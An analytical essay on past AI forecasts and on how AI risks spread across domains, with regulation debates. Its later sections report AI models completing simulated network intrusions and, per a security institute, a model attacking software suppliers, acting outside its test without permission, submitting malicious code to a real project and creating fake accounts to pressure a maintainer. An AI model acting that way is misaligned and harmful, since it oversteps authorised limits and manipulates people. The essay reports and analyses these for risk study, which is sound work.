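In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The next year Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, three founders of AI research, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual work. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks this belief may partly explain the optimism of the period. Early researchers supposed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. If so, they could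 find those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else, then apply them to other problems.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter doubted that a program that only played chess could ever beat everyone. He thought any program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to talk about poetry.

Deep Blue refuted both Simon's prediction and Hofstadter's. It won 30 years after Simon's deadline, and it could do nothing but play chess. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Davis considered Hofstadter's prediction already disproved after the 1996 match, even though Kasparov won it. He pointed out that Deep Blue could not determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. But he also thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, since Kasparov had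 won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Pelrine later beat the Go program KataGo in a similar way, although a narrow program had found KataGo's weakness first.

"I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said in the New York Times' *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* in February 1996. He now placed music and literature above chess. In the same article, the forecaster Paul Saffo suggested Go as a possible next test, or preparing a tax return that would not lead to an audit. Another specialised program passed the Go test twenty years later.

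Simon explained his own error by saying that he had expected selective search, and not brute force, to bring computers level with people. He put more weight on knowledge after the 1997 rematch. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, he and Toshinori Munakata noted that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since 1996. With four or five moves worth examining at each turn, doubling the speed deepens the search by

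log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, or log 2 / log 5 ≈ 0.43,

of one player's turn. That is too little to explain how much better the machine played, so they credited its improved knowledge of chess positions. They listed weather forecasting, scheduling and autonomous vehicles among the promising applications of AI, and argued that programs would have to learn patterns for themselves because programmers could not supply them all. This was good advice, but they gave no dates, so it hardly counts as a forecast.

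Other experts were too pessimistic. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits telling his students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players, when they needed only one. Experts made a similar mistake about Go before AlphaGo.

The chess forecasts went wrong because forecasters assumed that a machine must solve a problem with the same faculties people use. People need concentration, planning and imagination to play chess, but computers turned out to need much less. A superhuman result in one domain is therefore poor evidence about any other, unless there is a separate reason to think the same method will work there.

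### Simon's forecast about work, and expert systems

Simon also predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Muehlhauser gives the context for this prediction, which is often quoted as an example of early hype. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in handling rough physical environments, in some kinds of unstructured problem solving, and in face-to-face services. His date was badly wrong, but his view of physical work has held up much better and is an early version of the unevenness claim. His view of problem solving is weaker now that general models prove open conjectures.

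By the mid-1970s most researchers had stopped expecting human-level AI soon. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was in expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists for one job. Muehlhauser cites the program R1, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemicals company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. But investors can evidently overestimate narrow AI as well as general AI. Many of the firms selling expert systems failed within a few years, because the rules were expensive to maintain and broke down in cases their writers had not foreseen.

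### Self-driving cars by 2020

Around 2015, companies, officials and journalists predicted that driverless cars would soon be everywhere. The table lists forecasts collected by Piper (2020) in *It's 2020. Where are our self-driving cars?*, by Gizmodo, and by *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021).

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers by 2020 |
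| Business Insider | 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft trips in fully autonomous cars within five years |
| Anthony Foxx, US transport secretary | 2016 | Fully autonomous cars everywhere by 2021 |

None of these forecasts came true. Business Insider expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, but in November 2026 Waymo's whole fleet was about 4,500 cars.

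The forecasters had seen test cars cope with ordinary traffic and seem to have assumed that progress on the remaining situations would be just as fast. Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* attributes the later loss of confidence to the variety of situations drivers meet. Some people in the industry were more careful. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said in Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars* that nobody was close to a car that could drive in all conditions, although Toyota was among the companies that had announced self-driving cars for 2020.

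The roboticist Rodney Brooks kept a better record. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has graded every year since. He predicted that driverless taxi services would not reach ten major American cities before 2025, or 50 of the 100 largest before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) already counts the second prediction as correct. He assumed Waymo would be in ten cities by the end of the year. It reached 14 by September, but would have to more than triple that number by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong.

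A "no earlier than" prediction is easier to get right because it remains correct even if the event comes decades later. Brooks was also too cautious in places. He expected no driverless taxi to let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but Waymo already comes close to offering this.

Brooks (2026) replies in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the cars companies promised would drive themselves still depend on people. He describes a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's cars sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do at some of the dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks adds that "self-driving car" used to include a car that a family could own, but now means a taxi.

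His distinction is fair, but he introduced a separate grade for such cases only in 2025, after seeing how the technology had developed. The 2015 forecasts are still unfulfilled in their original meaning. If a taxi with remote support counts, they have come true several years late and in a few cities.

### Comprehensive AI Services

The most complete forecast of a future built from specialised systems was Comprehensive AI Services, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He started from the AI products of the time, such as translation and image recognition, which each performed a limited task. He expected such services to multiply until together they could do almost anything at a superhuman level, without any single agent that could do it all.

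The most important service in the scheme is the one that develops new services. Suppose a customer wants software that can design a bridge, and no such software exists. Some services interpret the request and clarify it with the customer. Others propose a design for the software, build and test it, then monitor it in use and upgrade it. Because the collection of services can add any other ability in the same way, Drexler regards it as generally intelligent, even though each service is specialised.

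He also expected the process to speed itself up, and gave a short argument for this:

1. AI will gradually automate all human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. AI will therefore gradually automate all of AI research.

On this view, AI helps improve AI just as better tools help people make better tools, and no system has to rewrite itself. The conclusion follows if the first step is true, but it does not settle whether specialised or general systems will do this work.

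Drexler based his case for specialised systems on good engineering practice. A translation program does not need the machinery for developing AI, and developers can test a fixed product thoroughly before releasing it. They can also pool the experience of thousands of cars to improve one driving system. He predicted that advanced services would arrive before general agents, which would then add little value. He also thought this path would be safer, which is a separate question from whether it would happen.

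The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied within days in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that specialised services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. A program might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents, for example, without understanding law as people do. But he doubted that separate services could compete with a unified system for long, because many tasks do not divide neatly. To write his reply, he had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. He also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to combine them.

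OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. In a 2023 review of his forecast, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one general technology could now translate, summarise, converse, answer medical questions and write computer code. He conceded that this greatly weakened his argument that a unified system would be too complex, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he maintained that his overall picture still fitted because "generality facilitates specialization". Companies adapt general models to particular jobs through fine-tuning and prompts, which makes them cheaper and more reliable.

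RT-2 and the proof checker that Claude wrote both support that statement. However, the statement reverses the order in Drexler's original forecast. In 2019 he expected general capability to emerge from many specialised services, but by 2023 he was describing specialised services that people make from a general model. His prediction about a service that develops other services has held up well, since general models can now write narrow programs on request. His prediction that the components would mostly be specialised has held up poorly in language, coding and mathematics, but better in weather forecasting and protein structure.

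Ngo anticipated language models better with his point about shared faculties than Drexler did in his report. He was less accurate about how they would arise, since he leaned towards agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds, and the first widely capable models learned mostly from text.

### What surveys of experts can add

A survey doesn't rely on one person's judgement, but its respondents can all make the same mistake. The earliest known survey on human-level AI dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The first two groups, about 59% of the sample, wrongly expected such computers by 2022 at the latest.

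In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found that experts' dates for human-level AI were widely scattered and looked no better than those of non-experts. Credentials were also a poor guide in particular cases. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outside critic of the field, turned out to be much closer to the truth than the scientists who proposed its founding workshop, held at Dartmouth in 1956.

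Recent surveys are larger, and their answers depend heavily on the wording. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before, so respondents' views were changing quickly.

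A survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, came closer to asking whether current methods lead to general AI. Of its 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports scepticism about scaling alone, but not the specialist claim. A respondent could expect general AI to need one more idea, such as a way for models to keep learning, and still expect it soon. The answers also predate general models' main successes in mathematics.

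### Treating AI's present skills as fixed

Recent history gives good reason to doubt the common expectation that AI will get better at what it already does well and stay poor at everything else. In 2021 language models could write only short pieces of working code and could not reliably do arithmetic. By 2025 they were writing programs on their own, and in 2026 they proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Plans that relied on a current weakness also soon became outdated. In 2023 some people worked hard at phrasing requests to get the best performance from a model, and within a couple of years newer models had made most of that skill unnecessary. On this argument, the simplest extrapolation is that AI will keep gaining abilities it now lacks.

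The argument from past reversals is a good reply to anyone who treats AI's current weaknesses as permanent. It is much weaker support for predicting that a particular weakness will disappear, because people remember the gaps that closed. Suppose AI had 20 clear weaknesses in 2018 and has since overcome eight, a rate of 40%. Someone who recalls only the famous reversals will count eight successes out of eight, while someone who looks only at what AI still does badly will count 12 failures out of 12. Both would need the original list to find the actual rate.

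Brooks's 2018 list of predictions is one of the few available. He predicted that before 2028 no robot in use would be able to carry a parcel from a van into a house, or help an elderly person with several tasks such as washing and getting out of bed. In mid-2026 he reported no real visible progress on either, although AI had transformed the writing of text and code in the more than eight years since his forecast. Brooks grades his own predictions, and he has an interest in the outcome because he builds robots of a different kind. Armstrong and colleagues found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions were surprisingly good but that his own assessment of them was very inaccurate, which is a reason to have other people grade Brooks's predictions.

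Even an accurate estimate of how fast AI closed one kind of capability gap could not safely be used to predict how fast it will close another. Plentiful data and easy ways to check answers helped AI with code and mathematics, but a robot that lifts a frail person has neither. General models or better simulators might remove those obstacles, but the speed at which AI learned to write programs is of little use in predicting when that will happen.

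## How risks are distributed if capability is concentrated

The risk-by-domain claim holds that AI is dangerous only in the domains where it is strong. The reasoning is that people won't use AI for dangerous work it does badly. No hospital, for example, will let a robot lift frail patients until it can do so safely, so the domains where AI is weak may seem to need little supervision. The claim should fit specialised systems best, since each works in only one domain, and their accidents show how the harm happens.

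### Failures in rare conditions

In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi pulled over after a collision, which is normally good driving, but a pedestrian was trapped underneath. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) argues that the crash should have led to an examination of the whole industry. Eight months after that crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning and also tried to pull over. The barrier caught on the car, which pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. According to Bauranov, federal records from the two years after the Cruise crash include cases of other robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

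In each case, a rule that nearly always works failed in a situation that called for the opposite. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* blames faulty software for earlier crashes, such as when a Pony.ai car hit a sign in 2021 and a TuSimple truck hit a concrete barrier in 2022. It argues that human error has moved from the driver, at the end of the chain of events, to the programmer at the beginning. A programmer's error is harder to deal with because it stays hidden until the conditions that trigger it arise, as KataGo's misjudgement of encircled stones did for years.

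But a bad outcome is not always a software failure. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* points out that a car may brake sharply, hit somebody anyway, and still have done better than a human driver, who would have hit the person at a higher speed. Comparison with a human driver is the right way to judge a single crash, but it does not excuse a recurring fault.

These cases mostly support the risk-by-domain claim. The harm happened on the road, and road-safety agencies have the records and the powers to investigate it. Bauranov complains that other companies did not learn enough from one company's crash, a problem that a good regulator of the sector could fix.

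### The same error everywhere at once

Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one car is usually present in thousands. With human taxi drivers, one may misread a closed lane and the next may read it correctly.

Suppose ten national weather agencies must warn of the same violent storms, and each misses 5% of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given storm is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion, and the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten instead rely on one model that misses 5% of storms, they all miss the same ones, so both chances are 5%.

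Real agencies would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a shared fault makes all ten miss the same 2.5% of storms, and their other errors are independent. If each agency still misses 5% of storms overall, its independent error rate q on the remaining storms satisfies 0.025 + 0.975q = 0.05, so q is about 2.6%.

| | Independent errors | Half of each agency's errors shared | One model for all |
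|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of agencies that miss a storm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one misses it | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten miss it | About 1 in 10 trillion | 2.5% | 5% |

The average is the same in every column, so an agency that checked only its own record would notice no difference. Partial independence helps less than one might expect, because removing half of the shared errors only halves the chance that all ten fail.

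Suppose the shared model misses 1% of storms, while ten national agencies each miss 5%, independently of one another. If each country acts only on its own agency's warnings, it is better off with the shared model, which misses a fifth as many. But if neighbours pass warnings on, so that one alarm protects everybody, the ten agencies are far safer, because a storm goes unannounced only if all ten miss it.

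Buying ten different models would not guarantee independence, because most of the leading AI weather models learned from the same reanalysis.

### Loss of human skill and fallback systems

People can take over from a failed system only if they still know how to do the job. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues measured whether doctors who perform colonoscopies kept their skill after their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction, using the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer.

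*AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*, from HMP Global Learning Network, reports that the adenoma detection rate without AI assistance fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after exposure to AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the effect could be slight or very large. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before the exposure.

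In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon calls the study the first real-world evidence that might indicate a loss of skill from using AI in colonoscopy. Her caution is justified because the study was observational, as *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) notes. Doctors may have chosen different patients for unaided examinations once they had the AI, or the clinics may have become busier. A trial that withdrew the AI on randomly chosen days would be more convincing.

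A loss of skill can be worth accepting. Suppose a tool raises detection by 5 percentage points while it works but has lowered the doctors' unaided rate by 6. Patients gain on average if the tool works more than 6/11 of the time, or about 55%, and most hospital software works far more often than that. But the losses would all fall on days when the tool was down, and an outage might affect every hospital that had bought it at once.

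Fallback systems can disappear too. A weather centre might switch off an expensive physics-based model once an AI model scored better. It would then lose both its fallback and the analysis of the current atmosphere that the AI model starts from.

### Misuse of scientific tools

A program that predicts how proteins or chemicals behave works just as well for a user who intends harm. The danger in this case comes from the system's strength, which is consistent with the risk-by-domain claim, and making the system more accurate does not reduce it.

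A superhuman tool for one task removes only one obstacle to a harmful project. Suppose the project has five steps, and a group has an independent 20% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. A tool that makes one step certain raises this to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A general assistant that makes every step only 50% likely to succeed gives a chance of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, about twenty times as high as with the specialised tool. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Morris and colleagues worry about a general rise in middling abilities.

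The same arithmetic favours defence at several points. A measure that makes any one step much harder protects against every project that needs that step, whichever AI the group behind the project has used.

### The argument for managing risk domain by domain

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this kind of defence. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. They recommend resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They also think nobody can give a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe in the way an insurer can for a house fire. They would therefore spend public money on monitoring and research instead of basing restrictions on such estimates.

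The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will change the labour market slowly, but not their view of its risks. He argues that new dangers that even developers don't expect can emerge in many domains, which may justify extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from releasing a model. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs, but thinks jobs are the wrong test of whether a technology is normal.

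Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Governments did all this to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, but they could control enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are public and rivals catch up within months. Restrictions would therefore have to keep expanding, from the leading models to freely downloadable ones and eventually to research. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software in this way but later gave up, and encryption now protects online banking.

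Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of resilience comes from computer security. Automated tools for finding software flaws have been superhuman for years, in that no unaided person can search code on the same scale. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic genetic material, tracking dangerous substances and paying trusted experts to look for gaps.

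Kapoor and Narayanan's position is weaker than the risk-by-domain claim that harm stays where AI is strong. They say that defenders should protect the places where harm might occur, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as at real risk. They also admit that an attacker, unlike a business, does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. They describe the American federal government as bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs. If they are right, resilience might not be built in time, even if it is the best policy in principle.

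Drexler's case for safety rests on how engineers design the systems. Each of his proposed specialised AI services has a limited task, budget and deadline. Suppose a customer asks for a bridge design within an hour, and the service's score falls with every extra resource it uses and every effect it has outside the task. Taking over more computers would lower the score, so even a very capable service should not attempt it. Drexler would also have some services propose plans and others look for faults in them, with no memory of earlier exchanges, so that they could not easily cooperate to deceive people.

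Those checks work only if the checkers differ. Copies of one general model may all miss the same errors, like the ten agencies with a single weather model, and companies now build many of their services on the same few general models. Drexler himself warned that a world of AI services could empower malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build. In his 2023 review, he added that language models can readily play a harmful agent, which he found far from reassuring.

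Competition is another difficulty for Drexler's bounded services. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts on its own will tend to beat one that waits for a person to approve each step. If so, customers might prefer less bounded systems even when engineers can build bounded ones.

### Cyberattack and AI research as pivotal domains

A chess program's skill is useless outside chess, but some skills give access to other domains. An AI that cannot nurse a patient might still be able to disable a hospital's computers. On this view, a few domains matter much more than the rest, and the main candidates are cyberattack and AI research.

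The best recent evidence on cyberattack is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

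Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results. The costs and times are medians.

| Model | Successful runs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts, so this result does not prove that the model always succeeds. Even a 78% success rate would be alarming at that price. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its test networks.

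The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended. The test is therefore strong evidence of the models' skill but weaker evidence about what a criminal could do with the public versions against an alert company.

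The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with older security tools looks less reassuring after this result, because those tools find flaws that a person still has to exploit, while the models carried out the whole intrusion. Defenders can also use the models to test their own networks, and $168 is a small price for a test, but a school with no security staff cannot fix the flaws it finds.

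The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that AI models increasingly gain cyber skill as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, without special training. A company therefore cannot treat cyber skill as a separate domain and avoid it simply by leaving hacking out of training.

AI research could have wider effects, because better research methods can improve AI in many domains at once. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own work. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main estimate, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR tentatively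 attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Progress in AI comes partly from using more computing power and partly from better methods, so if only the methods have accelerated, they must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing contribute equally, then

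rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing),

and with computing unchanged, labour must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. She then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12.

The squaring makes this result very sensitive to METR's estimate. On the same assumptions, and before allowing for harder ideas, an overall pace of 1.4 would need about 3 times as much labour, and a pace of 1.1 would need about 30 to 45% more. Cotra's tenfold figure is plausible if the pace has doubled, but it does not confirm that doubling.

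Faster research would also shorten the lag between domains. Suppose abilities in two domains double every 4 months and the weaker domain trails by 24 months. If research halves the doubling time in both, the lag falls to 12 months. This would undermine any plan that relies on having years to prepare each sector in turn. However, much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Domains that need slow physical trials, such as nursing or warehouse picking, may gain much less, and their lag behind software could grow for a while.

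A pivotal ability need not be immediately dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The worry is that models might become dangerous soon after crossing it.

### General agents as the main danger

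A third group of researchers thinks specialised systems are the wrong place to look for evidence about these risks. AlphaZero can only choose moves in a game, and those moves affect nothing beyond the board. An agent with a command line and an internet connection can do almost anything a person can do at a computer, including writing programs, sending messages and opening accounts. The record of chess engines is therefore no evidence of whether such an agent will stay within its instructions.

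According to the AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. In one of the institute's own cyber tests, a model also acted outside the simulation without permission. The institute's October 2026 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

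This behavior does not fit the risk-by-domain claim. The model's task was in computer security, but the fake accounts were a form of social pressure. A regulator who had licensed the model only as a security tool would not have been looking for that.

Operators can limit what an agent can reach by restricting its permissions, keeping logs and requiring approval for serious actions, as they do with employees. This would probably prevent many accidents. But the restrictions are software, and Zero Energy was a carefully secured network with no planted way in. The better general agents become at cyberattack, the less their operators can rely on computer security to contain them. The argument about pivotal domains and the argument about agents therefore strengthen each other.

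Specialised systems do teach something about agents. UPS's first routing program optimised its written objective and produced routes that drivers could not use. KataGo kept losing to new forms of one attack after nine rounds of training against that attack. Go has perfect rules and a limited board, so there is little reason to expect a similar number of rounds to make an agent reliable in an office. Specialised systems offer no example of a program working around its overseers, so researchers have to study that in general agents directly.

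### Sector rules, capability thresholds and tool AI

The three positions lead to different laws. People who expect risk to stay within domains will regulate uses, and people who worry about pivotal abilities will regulate the models that have them. Those who most fear general agents may want to stop developers from building the most capable agents.

| Approach | What the rule applies to | Position in late 2026 |
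|---|---|---|
| Sector rules | A particular use, such as carrying passengers on certain roads | Vehicle permits in force; main EU duties for high-risk uses not yet in force |
| Capability thresholds | A general model with a dangerous ability | Company policies, EU duties for the largest models and American proposals |
| Tool AI | Systems that combine high ability, breadth and autonomy | Proposals only |

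Vehicle permits show a strength of sector rules. Because the permits cover particular places and conditions, California could bar Waymo from freeways without stopping its service on city streets. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a proposal by Marcus Nolte and colleagues to make such rules more exact by specifying how a vehicle must behave in each driving scenario, then tracing the abilities it needs back to the data and models used in training. Another team wants regulators to monitor the AI throughout the vehicle's life, which makes sense because an update can introduce a fault overnight.

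The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea across many sectors. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening applicants for jobs or loans, and places duties on the companies that supply or use AI for them. A list of uses leaves a gap, because a hospital may comply with every rule about medical AI and still have its records stolen by an attacker using a model that no medical regulator has examined.

Capability thresholds are meant to fill that gap. OpenAI's "Critical" level is one, and Anthropic has another for AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met when progress is running, or the company expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected and not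 on what it had observed from current models.

The companies set both thresholds in their own policies. EU law uses a cruder threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computing power is easy to count in advance, but it is a poor guide to which abilities will appear. Tests measure abilities more directly, but only once the model exists. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer than it did.

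American legislators want to go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 20 November 2026) reported Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan had released a new version of her FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum national standards and treat AI that builds better AI as a source of catastrophic risk. Neither the Californian proposals nor Trahan's bill had yet become law.

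The White House has been less consistent. In May, after Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, the administration proposed compulsory checks before release, modelled on drug approval. The Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* describes the instinct as understandable but identifies the weak defences of critical infrastructure as the larger problem. The June executive order provided only for voluntary early access to models. Yet the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as de facto licensing, which is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan had feared.

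There is disagreement about how much time such controls can give defenders. The AI Security Institute found that freely downloadable models had narrowed their lag in cyber skill, which had been 6 to 10 months in 2025, but cautioned that this did not show whether they would match more recent leaps as quickly. Even a few months could be valuable, but that would depend almost entirely on whether defenders used them to repair their systems.

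The most radical proposal is to build specialised tools instead of general AI. Its best-known advocates are the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold has superhuman ability but little generality or autonomy, and a driverless car is autonomous but only on the road. Aguirre would leave such systems largely alone, limit the computing power that developers may use for the largest models, and make developers strictly liable for systems that combine all three properties. Tegmark uses the term "tool AI" for controllable systems that help people reach specific goals.

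This proposal takes the third position seriously and would keep many of the benefits of AI, including weather forecasts, protein structures and delivery routes. The losses would be greatest in mathematics, where the best results have come from general models, and in building specialised tools. Claude has written a proof checker, for example, and other general models have improved routing software. Without such models, engineers would have to build more of these tools by hand, as they did before.

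Enforcement would also require a legal boundary between a tool and a general system. A company could sell a model as a coding assistant even if it could do much more, and a user could connect several permitted tools into a system that behaves like an agent. Experts already disagree about whether AlphaFold 3, which deals only with molecules, is general-purpose.
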